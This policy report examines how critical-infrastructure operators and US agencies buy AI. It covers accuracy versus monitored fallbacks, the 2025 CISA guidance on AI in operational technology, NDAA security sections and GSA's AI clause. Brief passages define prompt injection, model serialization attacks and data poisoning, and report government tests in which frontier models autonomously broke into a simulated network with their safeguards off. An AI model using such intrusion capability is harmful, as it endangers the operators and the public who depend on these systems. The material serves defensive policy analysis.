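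Economists argue that if buyers treat silence as bad news, every seller with something good to report will report it, and only the worst will stay silent. But this works only if buyers can check what sellers report and reject bids that omit it, and many cities can do neither. Sellers must also know the quality of what they are selling. A company that builds on someone else's model may not know how that model was trained, and if it doesn't, asking it more questions will not produce the answer.

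Akerlof pointed to guarantees, brand names and licences as remedies when buyers can't judge quality for themselves. A guarantee is evidence of quality because it costs more to offer on a bad product than on a good one. A supplier that promises to diagnose any serious failure within ten days, and to pay if it doesn't, has a reason to build in the logging that makes diagnosis possible.

### What infrastructure operators have told researchers

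Published evidence on how infrastructure operators make these choices is thin, and most of it comes from interviews. *Adopting AI to Protect Industrial Control Systems* (Fung, Zeng and Bauer, 2025) examines why AI-based attack detectors remain uncommon in industrial plants, based on interviews with 18 practitioners who protect such plants. The practitioners had little trust in vendors' technology, and their plants collected limited data. Practitioners also often struggled with work that comes after detection, such as diagnosing an alarm. This suggests that they would value explanations of alarms more than slightly better alarms, but the interviews did not measure how much accuracy they would give up for explanations.

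Flå, Thieme and colleagues interviewed staff at ten Norwegian companies in oil and gas, food and drink, and electricity for *Cybersecurity Challenges in Industrial Control Systems*. *Cybersecurity Practices in Industrial Automation and Control Systems* (2026), a study of Croatian companies that install such systems, summarises what appear to be the same interviews. The interviews found that companies paid little attention to security when buying and could see little of the risks in their supply chains. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, adds in *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* that many infrastructure providers lack the expertise that AI systems require. If so, their purchases may reflect what they could check more than what they valued.

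A choice experiment would give a more direct answer. Researchers show people pairs of imaginary products that differ in several ways and work out from their choices how much each feature matters. An operator might choose between a detector with 95% recall and one with 90% recall whose supplier guarantees a diagnosis within a week. Such experiments are common in health care, but none of the infrastructure studies above included one.

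### Accuracy against explanation in health care

*Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 28 choice experiments with patients, clinicians and the public. Across the 30 uses of AI it compared, effectiveness was the most important feature in 17. The way a product presented its results was the least important in nine, although researchers had often included it in their experiments.

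Citizens' juries give people more time to think. For *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (2021), van der Veer, Riste and colleagues held two juries of 18 people in February 2019, one in Manchester and one in Coventry. Each jury spent five days questioning experts and discussing four uses of AI. For each use, the jurors chose between three systems: one that was less accurate than human experts but fully explained its decisions, one that matched the experts and partly explained its decisions, and one that beat the experts but explained nothing.

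| Use of AI | Least accurate, full explanation | As accurate as experts, partial explanation | Most accurate, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Choosing job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In health care, jurors wanted the system that would save the most lives. One group compared a kidney match to a lottery win, where nobody needs to know the order in which the balls came up. For jobs and criminal justice, more jurors wanted an explanation, partly to help rejected people improve their prospects and partly to let humans find and correct biases.

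*Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts* (Hunsicker, König and Langer, 2025) put participants closer to a buyer's position by asking 468 people online to choose a system as if they were going to deploy it. Participants again favoured accuracy more in medicine than in hiring, finance or law. Their choices did not depend on whether the researchers described a system by its accuracy or its error rate, or on whether participants had to justify the choice. The wording did change how trustworthy they thought the system was.

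These results give only tentative support for putting accuracy first at a water plant, where a mistake can also cost lives. Van der Veer and colleagues set the accuracy levels to offer jurors a clear choice, not to match real products. The jurors could take those levels as given, while a buyer has to ask whether a seller's figure will hold after a change of season or during an attack. The jurors were also considering explanations for the person affected by a decision, but an engineer needs to know why a detector failed so that it doesn't fail again. The jurors' wish to find and correct biases is closer to the engineer's need, and they gave it as a reason for accepting lower accuracy.

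Security was not one of the options in either study or in *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026), in which finance professionals ranked accuracy, ease of understanding, compliance, cost and speed.

### A less accurate product with a monitor

A calculation shows when lower accuracy can be worth accepting. Suppose two products cost the same and each would make 100,000 decisions. Product A makes 1,000 errors, and nobody notices them in time. Product B makes 3,000 errors, but its runtime monitor catches 80% of them. The monitor also rejects 3% of B's correct outputs. Every rejected case goes to a fallback, such as a member of staff or a simpler controller.

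1. The monitor catches 2,400 of B's errors and leaves 600 unnoticed.
2. It also rejects 2,910 of the 97,000 correct outputs.
3. The fallback therefore handles 5,310 cases.

B has 400 fewer unnoticed errors than A and costs 5,310 fallbacks. If an unnoticed error costs E and a fallback costs F, B is cheaper when

400E > 5,310F, so E / F > 13.3

For example, if checking a case takes $20 of staff time, B is the better choice when an unnoticed error costs more than about $265. A missed sepsis case would easily cost more than that, but a slightly wrong demand forecast at three in the morning might not.

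The result depends heavily on the monitor.

| Assumption changed | Unnoticed errors with B | Fallbacks with B | B is cheaper if an unnoticed error costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 5,310 | 13 fallbacks |
| Monitor catches 90% of errors | 300 | 5,610 | 8 fallbacks |
| Monitor catches 70% of errors | 900 | 5,010 | 50 fallbacks |
| Monitor catches 60% of errors | 1,200 | 4,710 | B is never cheaper |
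| Monitor rejects 1% of correct outputs | 600 | 3,370 | 8 fallbacks |
| Monitor rejects 10% of correct outputs | 600 | 12,100 | 30 fallbacks |
| Fallback is wrong in 5% of cases | about 865 | 5,310 | 39 fallbacks |

If the monitor catches less than two thirds of the errors, A is better however much harm an error does. The three monitors in the landing study together caught 48% of errors, which would leave B with 1,560 unnoticed errors. The quality of the fallback matters almost as much. If staff get more than about 7.5% of the rejected cases wrong, their mistakes cancel out B's advantage. That could happen if they are overloaded, and at one decision a minute, B would send them about 76 cases a day.

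### Fail-controlled classifiers

Product B is a fail-controlled classifier, which Zoppi, Khokhar and colleagues (2024) define in *Fail-Controlled Classifiers* as one that can withhold an answer flagged as probably wrong, so that the rest of the system can respond safely. Ideally it would withhold all of its wrong answers and none of its right ones. In effect, they recommend measuring the monitor's recall and precision at flagging errors, which for B are 80% and 45% (2,400 of 5,310 rejections). A seller who reports only recall can make a poor monitor look excellent, because a monitor that rejects every answer also catches every error.

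Zoppi and colleagues tested several monitors on three datasets from computer and control systems. They left some kinds of attack or fault out of the training data so that these would be new to the classifier in the test. One monitor, a small decision tree, rejected inputs it classed as unfamiliar. The table shows how this monitor performed with a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. The last column repeats the calculation for product B with each monitor's catch and rejection rates.

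| Data | Errors without monitor | Errors left | Errors caught | Correct outputs rejected | B is cheaper if an unnoticed error costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air and oil leaks | 12.6% | 0.1% | 99% | 0.1% | 3 fallbacks |
| Attacks on a network | 12.3% | 2.4% | 81% | 15% | 40 fallbacks |
| Faults in software services | 6.3% | 2.5% | 60% | 4.4% | B is never cheaper |

The same type of monitor was nearly perfect on one set of data and too weak to justify B on another. A decision tree learns from examples, so a buyer should also ask which unfamiliar inputs the seller trained it on, because the ones it meets in use may look different.

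A simpler monitor, which rejected any answer with a confidence below 80%, varied even more. On the network data, it withheld 62% of the answers from one classifier and 0.02% of those from another. A bidder could say that either product "rejects low-confidence outputs". Zoppi and colleagues call their experiments preliminary, but the results vary enough to show that a buyer cannot judge a monitor's performance from a seller's test on other data.

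The consequences of a fallback also depend on the system. If a car's reading of a road sign is uncertain, the car can check its map. Railway equipment can stop when a component fails to respond several times in a row, but an aircraft can't stop in flight.

### Should accuracy come first?

The strongest argument for choosing the more accurate product is that a buyer can add a monitor to it. If A had B's monitor, with the same catch and rejection rates, it would leave 200 unnoticed errors and need 3,770 fallbacks, fewer of each than B. A's remaining errors may be harder to catch, since extra training tends to fix the easy cases. Still, a buyer should ask whether A can have a monitor before choosing B, which makes three times as many errors.

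Accuracy is also harder to fake than paperwork if the buyer does the testing. A tender that gives many points for assurance documents may reward the company with the best writers, as the FactSheets suggest. Every output that B's monitor rejects also takes up someone's time.

The argument against putting accuracy first is that a test score may not hold once conditions change or someone attacks the product, and without a monitor nobody would notice A's extra errors. Suppose a change in conditions triples both products' errors. If B's monitor still catches 80% of B's errors, B leaves 1,800 unnoticed and A leaves 3,000. B is then cheaper if an unnoticed error costs more than about eight fallbacks, down from 13 before the change. But the same change might weaken the monitor, so the monitor also needs testing under changed conditions.

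Diagnosis changes the comparison over time. If the supplier can use B's logs to find and remove a fault that causes half of B's errors, B will leave only 300 unnoticed errors in the next 100,000 decisions, and the break-even point will fall to about six fallbacks. If nobody can find out why A fails, it will keep making the same 1,000 errors. A buyer who expects to use a product for ten years should therefore give more weight to whether its faults can be repaired than one who needs it for a single season.

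Whether a buyer should put accuracy or assurance first depends on the consequences of an error. The more accurate product is usually the better buy when errors do little harm and are easy to reverse, and a long security questionnaire is then a waste of money. But if a single unnoticed error can injure someone, a buyer has good reason to refuse any product without a tested monitor and a safe fallback, even if it is the most accurate one available.

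### Minimum thresholds

A tender is a formal invitation to sellers to bid for a contract, with published rules for choosing the winner. The simplest way for a buyer to protect security in a tender is to set a minimum threshold that every bid must meet to be considered. A utility might reject any bid, however accurate the model, unless the supplier signs its model files, keeps earlier versions for rollback and records which version produced each output.

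While the European Union's AI Act was still a draft, Kieseberg, Tjoa and Holzinger wrote a guide with questions that buyers can ask sellers in interviews or tenders. It groups the questions under headings such as privacy, audit, source code, and control over data and models. By asking them, buyers also find out whether the seller has someone who can answer sensibly. Kieseberg and colleagues intend the guide only for sorting products at an early stage, and say it cannot be used to decide whether a system is safe.

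A threshold gives sellers no reason to do better than the minimum. If it is too high, it may exclude every bidder, or all the small ones. It also works badly for anything the buyer can't check, because a dishonest seller will claim to meet it.

### Weighted points

Most of the remaining differences between bids are matters of degree, which buyers often score with weighted points. The scale that converts results into points can matter more than the weights, though the weights get most of the attention. Suppose a tender gives up to 70 points for accuracy and 30 for assurance. Product A is 99% accurate and earns 10 points for assurance, while Product B is 97% accurate and earns 25.

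| Rule for accuracy points | A's total | B's total |
|---|---|---|
| 70 × accuracy | 69.3 + 10 = 79.3 | 67.9 + 25 = 92.9 |
| 70 for the best bid, 0 for the worst | 70 + 10 = 80 | 0 + 25 = 25 |

With the same weights, B wins easily under one rule and loses badly under the other. Under the first rule, the gap between 97% and 99% barely affects the score, even though B makes three times as many errors. Under the second, that gap is worth 70 points, and a gap of a tenth of a percentage point would be worth just as much.

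A buyer can avoid this by comparing expected costs instead. If an unnoticed error costs $1,000 and a fallback $20, A's errors cost $1,000,000 per 100,000 decisions, while B's errors and fallbacks together cost $706,200. The buyer adds these sums to the prices and compares the totals. If an unnoticed error costs only $100, the sums fall to $100,000 for A and $166,200 for B, and A is the better choice. Having to state what an error costs is uncomfortable, but it lets others challenge the judgement. The method does not suit rare disasters well because their cost and frequency are mostly guesswork, so a threshold is safer for them.

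### Trials on the buyer's own data

An estimate of expected cost is only as accurate as the figures used to calculate it, so the buyer needs to measure them. The buyer can do this in a trial, running each product silently on its own data, as a hospital can with a sepsis alarm. The buyer should keep the test cases secret until the trial, since a seller who has seen them can tune the product to do well on them.

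Such a trial has to be fairly large because the break-even point is so sensitive to the monitor's catch rate. Measuring a catch rate of about 80% to within 10 percentage points is not enough, since the true rate could be anywhere from 70% to 90%, and the break-even point anywhere from 50 fallbacks to eight. By the formula used for sepsis cases, measuring it to within 5 points with 95% confidence takes about 246 errors, or about 8,200 decisions with known correct answers at B's error rate of 3%. A control room can collect that many readings in days, but it may wait years for that many real emergencies. It would have to rely partly on staged faults and simulation, and accept less certainty.

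A buyer also learns little about security from an ordinary trial, because nobody is likely to attack the product during it. The buyer can hire testers to falsify sensor readings, replace the model file and try to disable the monitor. Diagnosis needs a separate test, in which staff could introduce a fault without telling the supplier, such as a sensor with the wrong units, and time how long the supplier's tools and engineers take to find it. The practitioners whom Fung and colleagues interviewed had trouble with this kind of diagnosis, and the researchers recommend interactive pilot projects to earn practitioners' trust.

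Small utilities, like small hospitals, may lack the money and staff for a trial. They could share the cost of one, although each would still need to check the winning product on its own equipment. They could also tell one another how products performed after purchase, as Kuehnert and colleagues suggest for members of the GovAI Coalition. A supplier that took six months to explain a failure in one town would then find it harder to sell to the next, which would give it a reason to spend money on diagnosis before anyone asked for an explanation.

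## The 2025 guidance on AI in industrial plants

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) includes a list that operators can start from when deciding what to ask an AI supplier. Nine agencies from the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand issued the guidance jointly on 3 December. It is for organisations that run essential services such as power and water, and it covers AI in operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor or control physical processes.

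The agencies organise their advice under four principles:

1. Understand AI. Staff should learn how models fail and keep the skills to run the plant without them.
2. Consider whether AI suits the job. An established tool may do it with less risk, and a plant that does choose AI has to protect its data and question its suppliers.
3. Establish governance and assurance. Managers should decide who is responsible for each model, and staff should test it on separate equipment before using it in the live plant.
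4. Build in oversight and failsafes. Staff should monitor and log what the model does, and plan for its failure.

Under the first principle, the agencies want staff to be able to check a model's output by other means. For example, if a model predicts that a pump will soon fail, a technician can measure the pump's temperature and vibration, or listen to it, before shutting it down.

### AI uses by control layer

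The agencies sort uses of AI with the Purdue model, a common way of dividing an industrial site into levels.

| Level | What it contains | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Supplying data to train models |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a safe state |
| 2 | Supervisory systems and displays for one process | Spotting early signs of equipment faults |
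| 3 | Site-wide systems, including databases of past readings | Predicting maintenance needs, advising operators |
| 4 and 5 | Office and business networks | Language models and AI agents for business processes, threat detection across plant and office data |

The agencies present the table only as a set of established and possible uses of AI, so a use can appear in it without being safe. A commentary in CyberScoop nevertheless describes the table as a map of where AI belongs.

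The level affects how long people have to catch a mistake. Staff may take days to act on a maintenance forecast at level 3, but a controller at level 1 can act on a wrong classification immediately. The agencies therefore advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person can intervene.

### Language models and safety decisions

The agencies' firmest advice is that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. These models can produce plausible but false answers, and their developers usually build in some randomness, so the same question can get different answers. Such errors could affect a plant without any intruder. In CyberScoop's example, a model at a water plant misinterprets unusual sensor readings and recommends a change that alters the chemical dose.

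Randomness also makes failures harder to diagnose. When engineers replay the readings from an incident, the model may give a different, harmless answer. An operator can often reduce the randomness through a setting, which would help engineers reproduce the failure but wouldn't prevent false answers.

The advice is unclear about models that inform safety decisions without making them. A model that condenses fifty alarms into a paragraph for the control room makes no safety decision, but if it omits an important alarm, the operator may make a bad one. The agencies list this over-reliance on AI among the risks. A cautious plant manager would treat such a summary as part of the safety decision whenever staff might act on it without checking the alarms.

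### Sending data out without letting AI in

Many AI products run on a computer outside the control network, often the supplier's. The agencies prefer arrangements in which the plant pushes data out to the model and the model has no standing access to the plant. In a typical arrangement:

1. A computer inside the plant selects the readings the model needs and sends them over a one-way link to a storage area outside.
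2. The model reads them there and produces a recommendation.
3. An engineer considers the recommendation and makes any change through the plant's usual procedure.

An intruder who takes over the model's computer then has no open connection back to a pump or valve. But the intruder can still falsify the recommendation, and the engineer may accept it. An attacker can also steal readings collected outside the plant and use them to plan more precise damage. The arrangement can't be used for a model that runs inside a level 1 controller, which has to rely on the agencies' other safeguards.

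### Logs and thresholds for fallback

The agencies advise operators to log each model's inputs and outputs with timestamps, under an identity that distinguishes the AI from people and other machines. After a failure, these logs let investigators tell whether the model received false readings, gave a wrong answer despite accurate readings, or gave a right answer that someone ignored. Operators should also record the model's version, although the agencies do not include it in their list of items to log.

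They also tell operators to set thresholds for returning to non-AI control, for example when a model's performance falls too low. They suggest no figures for these thresholds. Performance can also be slow to measure. If a model predicts failures 30 days ahead, staff may have to wait a month to find out whether the prediction was right.

For a maintenance model, the agencies recommend a quicker check called statistical process control, which flags outputs far outside their usual range. Suppose a model normally predicts about 20 hours of downtime a month, with a standard deviation of 4 hours. A limit of three standard deviations would flag any prediction below 8 or above 32 hours. This would catch a sudden fault, such as a sensor that starts reporting in the wrong units. Staff still need to check some machines by hand, because the limit would miss a model that had stopped responding to wear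 and kept predicting 20 hours while a machine was failing.

### What to ask suppliers

Some OT devices now come with AI built in, so a plant can acquire a machine learning component without intending to. The agencies tell operators to demand the following from suppliers.

| Request | How it helps | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit details of AI features, agreed in the contract | Staff know which components to monitor, and which to suspect after a failure | A description doesn't show how often a feature is wrong |
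| A software bill of materials (a list of the product's software components), with the source and location of its models | When researchers find a flaw in a software library, staff can check whether the product contains it | The list need not cover training data |
| Notice if the supplier finds that the AI can give improper advice or act inappropriately | A failure at one plant can warn the others | The supplier has to look for such failures |
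| Limits on how the supplier uses, sends and stores plant data | Attackers and competitors have fewer chances to learn how the plant works | A supplier without the data may be unable to reproduce a fault |
| Operation on site, without a constant internet or cloud connection | Attackers lose a way in, and the product keeps working if the connection fails | The plant may have to install updates itself |
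| Operator control over switching AI features off | Staff can contain a suspect feature and see whether the fault persists without it | The rest of the product has to work without the feature |

The notice of improper advice goes beyond the usual disclosure rules. NERC's purchasing standard for grid operators covers security incidents and known vulnerabilities, but a model can give dangerous advice without either. If hospitals had made such an agreement for sepsis alarms, a supplier that discovered the problem with late scores would have had to tell them.

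The bill of materials is of limited use for AI because its minimum contents are the same as for other software, essentially what the components are and where they came from. That information would help staff find a vulnerable library but not poisoned training data. A G7 working group has discussed adding elements that describe AI systems.

The list does not require the supplier to help find the cause of a failure or to keep earlier versions for rollback. An operator who wants either requirement has to add it.

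### The generator example

The agencies illustrate their advice with a fictional company that is considering AI to predict failures of an industrial generator 30 days ahead. The company sets three measures of success, all concerning savings or output: 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and a 10% improvement in overall equipment effectiveness.

The guidance lists safety and security requirements separately. The company must protect the collected data and log any access or changes to it. Data collection must not push network use above 80% of bandwidth, to leave room for control messages. False alarms must be rare, and every alarm must give staff enough context to act on it.

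The only risk given in the example is that a wrong prediction could lead the company to replace equipment too early. The example leaves out the opposite error, failing to predict a generator failure, which is usually more dangerous. A system could make this error often and still meet the savings targets.

Suppose a company has 40 generators and eight fail each year. An unexpected failure puts a generator out of service for 100 hours, while a planned repair takes 30, so without predictions the company loses 800 hours a year. The system checks every generator weekly and raises a false alarm in 1% of checks, or about 20 times a year, and each false alarm costs five hours of inspection. If it predicts only five of the eight failures, the yearly downtime is

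(5 × 30) + (3 × 100) + (20 × 5) = 550 hours

Downtime falls by 31%, comfortably beating the target, although three generators still fail without warning. Requiring false alarms to be "rare" is just as loose. Twenty a year could pass as rare even though four out of five alarms would be false. Elsewhere in the guidance, the agencies advise operators to compare the expected number of false alarms with the number of real events, which would reveal this problem.

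The company would therefore still need to specify:

- the share of failures the system must predict, and how far ahead
- the highest acceptable number of false alarms a year
- the loads, fuels and temperatures for which the supplier has tested the model
- the result that would send staff back to servicing generators at fixed intervals
- who investigates a missed failure, and which records the supplier must provide

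Even then, checking the first item would be slow. This company would need more than eleven years to collect 92 failures, the sample size calculated for the sepsis alarm, so it would have to share results with other owners of the same generator.

### How much force the guidance has

The guidance is voluntary. The agencies acknowledge that international technical standards for AI mainly suit office IT, and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards OT demands. Operators wanting to follow the guidance therefore have few agreed tests for assessing suppliers.

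Explanation tools are another gap. The agencies encourage operators to request explanations of AI outputs, but say it is an open question whether current techniques are adequate for OT. The water-plant results support this doubt, since even the best detector usually ranked the wrong device first. For now, logs and controlled experiments are a safer basis for diagnosis than explanations from the model or its supplier.

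The advice on updating models is also incomplete. The agencies recommend continually refining models with new plant data and warn about data poisoning, but they do not explain how staff should tell a real change in the plant from false readings. Grid operators face the same problem when demand appears to fall, because the readings could be false.

Voluntary advice can still influence purchases. A supplier that gets the same six requests from buyers in seven countries has a reason to prepare good answers. But a small utility buying one controller has little power to insist, because a supplier that refuses loses at most one sale.

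NIST, the American standards institute, plans more detailed guidance. *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a concept note dated 7 April, describes a version of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework for infrastructure operators. This version is meant to help operators turn their needs into requirements that developers and suppliers can act on, and to take account of old equipment and limited budgets.

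The examples in Sheh and Stanley's note include a plant monitoring system that is hardened against manipulated inputs and checks for conditions in which engineers have not verified it. Another example is a diagnostic assistant that uses an AI bill of materials to make its recommendations traceable. The note also includes AI agents that respond to cyberattacks autonomously, within tested limits. In a plant, those limits would need to be set carefully to fit the 2025 advice on human intervention, because disconnecting a suspect controller can itself disrupt the process.

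The note gives no thresholds, test methods or date for a draft. NIST is still asking operators where existing guidance is confusing, contradictory or missing.

### AI-enabled attacks and resilience

The nine agencies expected AI-enabled attacks on plants to increase. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has observed a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). The attackers exploited old weaknesses, but AI made their attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. The NCSC warned in *Cyber chief* that Britain would face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

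*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a test of the strongest models on a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models broke into the network without human help in every completed run. Constantin (2026) gives the figures in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

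| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was defending the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The target was also an office network, not a plant.

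Another test, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system. In April 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could not complete it. A newer version of the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

These results make the advice on standing access more urgent. If an attacker can take over a well-protected office network for a few hundred dollars, a permanent connection from an AI server there to the plant's controllers is a serious weakness. The results also mean a plant can't count on keeping every intruder out, so it needs to be able to keep running after one gets in. The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published on 17 November 2026 after four roundtables with nearly 70 participants, argues that this resilience should be a central aim of American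 AI security policy. Its 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration cover basic security, AI-enabled defences and continued operation during disruption.

Many plants would struggle with the last of these. *New report urges stronger OT security…* (The IT Nerd, 2026) cites a survey from the coalition's report in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours. A threshold for abandoning AI control does little good if the plant has no working alternative, either staff who can run it by hand or conventional automation that the attacker has not reached.

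John Strand, owner of the security company Black Hills Information Security, told The IT Nerd that the coalition's recommendations were all good advice but came 15 or 20 years late. He said that many old systems are hard to replace and that operators cannot isolate some of them without disrupting essential services. This is a strong reason not to expect quick improvement in existing plants, but it applies less to new AI products, because an operator can refuse a new connection more easily than it can remove one the plant already depends on.

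### Signs of uptake

There is little public evidence on whether operators have followed the 2025 guidance, and the available surveys do not measure this. In Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026), 87.7% of respondents were using, testing or planning to use AI for OT security, but only 7.9% had deployed it for more than one security function. Nozomi sells AI products for OT security, helped to sponsor the survey and contributed to the guidance. The figures show interest in AI, but not how many operators log its outputs or can switch it off.

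About 40% of the 1,000 professionals in a Cisco survey saw cybersecurity concerns as a major obstacle to adopting AI, according to dig.watch's *Cisco report highlights cybersecurity risks and benefits of industrial AI*. These concerns might lead a company to question its suppliers closely, or only to delay a purchase. Lee (2026) argues in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* that industrial companies are adopting AI faster than they are improving security monitoring. Lee runs Dragos, which sells OT security, so he has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

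A more useful survey would ask operators whether they have an inventory of their AI components, what result would make them stop using each component, and when they last practised running without it. It would also ask how many suppliers had agreed to the six requests, and whether those promises were in a contract the operator could enforce.

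## American purchasing clauses and commercial contract terms

A supplier can refuse a small utility's requests with little loss, but it can lose a whole market if a government makes the same requests a condition of purchase. Two large American buyers are moving towards such conditions for AI. Congress has told the Department of Defense to write security rules for the AI it buys, and the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies buy from, has written an AI clause. A private operator has to bargain for its terms, and often the most important is the limit on what the supplier pays after an accident.

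### The defence law

The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026 became law on 18 December 2025. In Section 1512, which deals with the Pentagon's own practices, the U.S. Congress (*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*, 2025) gave the Secretary of Defense 180 days to introduce a department-wide policy on AI security. The policy must cover tampering with models, attacks through suppliers, and "model serialization attacks", in which someone hides malicious code in a saved model file so that it runs when the file is loaded. These threaten any learned component. The policy must also cover threats that mainly concern language models, such as prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read.

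Section 1513 reaches the companies that sell to the Pentagon. The U.S. Congress (*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, 2025) requires a security framework that covers:

- insiders, and training for staff
- counterfeit parts and poisoned data in the supply chain
- deliberate tampering
- theft or accidental exposure of models and data
- continuous monitoring and incident reporting

The framework protects the model's settings, its source code, its training data and the software used to evaluate it. Including the evaluation software is sensible because an attacker who can alter it can make a poisoned model pass.

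The Secretary must then amend the defence contract rules, or take similar action, so that companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the Pentagon follow the framework. The framework is also meant to extend existing schemes such as the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks whether contractors protect sensitive information. Its strictest requirements should give the most capable AI systems protection similar to that of national security systems.

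Congress also told the Secretary to weigh the security benefits against the risk of slowing AI development, and to fit each requirement to the work a company does. Under that test, it would be easy to justify requiring every supplier to sign its model files, since signing takes little effort. It would be hard to justify requiring a company that supplies maintenance forecasts to secure its offices to the standard of an intelligence agency.

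Neither section limits how often a model may fail or requires a supplier to find out why it failed. Section 1533 comes closer. It creates a team to develop performance standards and testing procedures for the department's AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

### What had arrived by December 2026

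The section 1512 policy and a progress update on section 1513 were due on 16 June 2026, and a report to Congress on the Pentagon's AI security practices was due on 31 August. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) points out that the law sets no deadline for the section 1513 framework or the contract rules. Three weeks before the August deadline, a Washington Examiner commentary, *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*, described the report as still owed.

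By early December, there was no clear public evidence that the Pentagon had delivered any of these documents. It may still have met the deadlines, because the report and the update go to congressional committees and need not be published. But contractors cannot follow a framework they haven't seen, so section 1513 had probably not yet changed what most of them do.

CMMC, the certification scheme that the framework is supposed to extend, had also stalled. On 13 July, the Pentagon suspended its second phase, in which outside assessors would have begun checking many contractors on 10 November. Contractors still have to assess themselves, and Troutman Pepper Locke's *Years in the Making, Suspended in a Day* (2026) lists the underlying security and incident-reporting duties among those still in force.

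### Two drafts of GSA's clause

GSA published the first full draft of *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* on 6 March 2026. The draft applied to purchases of any kind of AI. It took its definition of American AI from M-25-22, the White House budget office's 2025 memorandum on how agencies should buy AI. The memorandum also tells agencies to protect government data and avoid becoming dependent on one vendor. GSA issued a revision of the draft on 17 June after strong objections from industry.

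| | 6 March draft | 17 June revision |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | AI of any kind | Large language models that process government data, unless they are incidental or part of a common commercial product |
| Disclosure | Every AI system used, within 30 days of award; known limitations and performance figures on request | Source code, model weights and trade secrets exempt |
| Incident notice | Within 72 hours, with daily updates; logs kept for 90 days | Unchanged |
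| Change notice | Within 7 days of finding that a change weakens safeguards or performance; 30 days before adding a new provider | Same periods, plus prompt notice of emergency changes and details of any rollback |
| Replacement of a model | Reasonable effort to give access to the new model for 30 days before a major change, 15 before a minor one | 30 days' notice, with access to both models for a minimum period |
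| Testing | Government may run its own secret tests at any time | Same, but it must explain its grounds before ending a contract over biased output |
| Other suppliers | Contractor answers for every company that provides the AI | Separate duties for developers, operators, integrators and service providers |
| Foreign AI | Banned, including components | Contractors must use American models as far as possible |

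Both drafts leave gaps for a buyer concerned about failures. The first draft takes its definition of "incident" from federal information security law, which covers compromised information and breaches of security rules. A decline in a model's accuracy would not normally count as an incident. The seven-day notice covers changes to the service, so a model that gets worse because the world has changed might trigger neither duty. The seven days run from when the contractor identifies the problem, so the worse version may already have been in use for months.

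The testing right is stronger because a buyer who can test the model in service with secret cases does not have to trust the seller's figures and can repeat the test after each update.

### The argument over responsibility

Many of the objections concerned who should be responsible for a model that passes through several companies. Palantir, which sells software that runs other companies' models, argued that it could not be responsible for models it doesn't control. Nvidia argued that the publisher of a freely available model can't carry out duties the contract passes down to it, because it may never see government data or know that an agency uses the model. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reports both arguments and quotes a coalition of sellers: "Contractors can only be responsible for matters within their control."

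This is fair for training, since a contractor that downloads a model cannot change the data it was trained on. But the contractor chose the model, and could have tested it, kept a copy of the tested version and refused to install a worse one. If neither the publisher nor the contractor is responsible for a failure, an agency has no one to turn to for a diagnosis. A contractor can agree to investigate a model's faults even if it can't guarantee that there will be none.

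GSA wanted to keep government data from being used to train commercial models or falling under foreign control. Civil-society groups shared this concern but, like the sellers, they disliked the "unbiased AI principles", which required models to be politically neutral. The June revision had made that requirement stricter by removing the words "commercial efforts".

GSA relaxed most of these terms in its final clause. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that contractors now pass duties down only to subcontractors that handle government data, and must use "best efforts" to vet them. The final clause replaces the list of neutrality principles with a requirement that contractors make reasonable efforts to have the model prioritise accuracy and acknowledge uncertainty. If the government ends a contract for cause, the contractor pays the cost of removing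 the system only up to 25% of the affected order's value.

GSA kept its right to run automated tests and can now suspend a model at any time, whereas before it could do so only until the supplier fixed a performance problem. Will (2026) reports in *'Hallelujah'* that Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology called the result a significant improvement, but that the Electronic Frontier Foundation's legal director worried about a remaining provision that lets the government test for "unsolicited ideological content".

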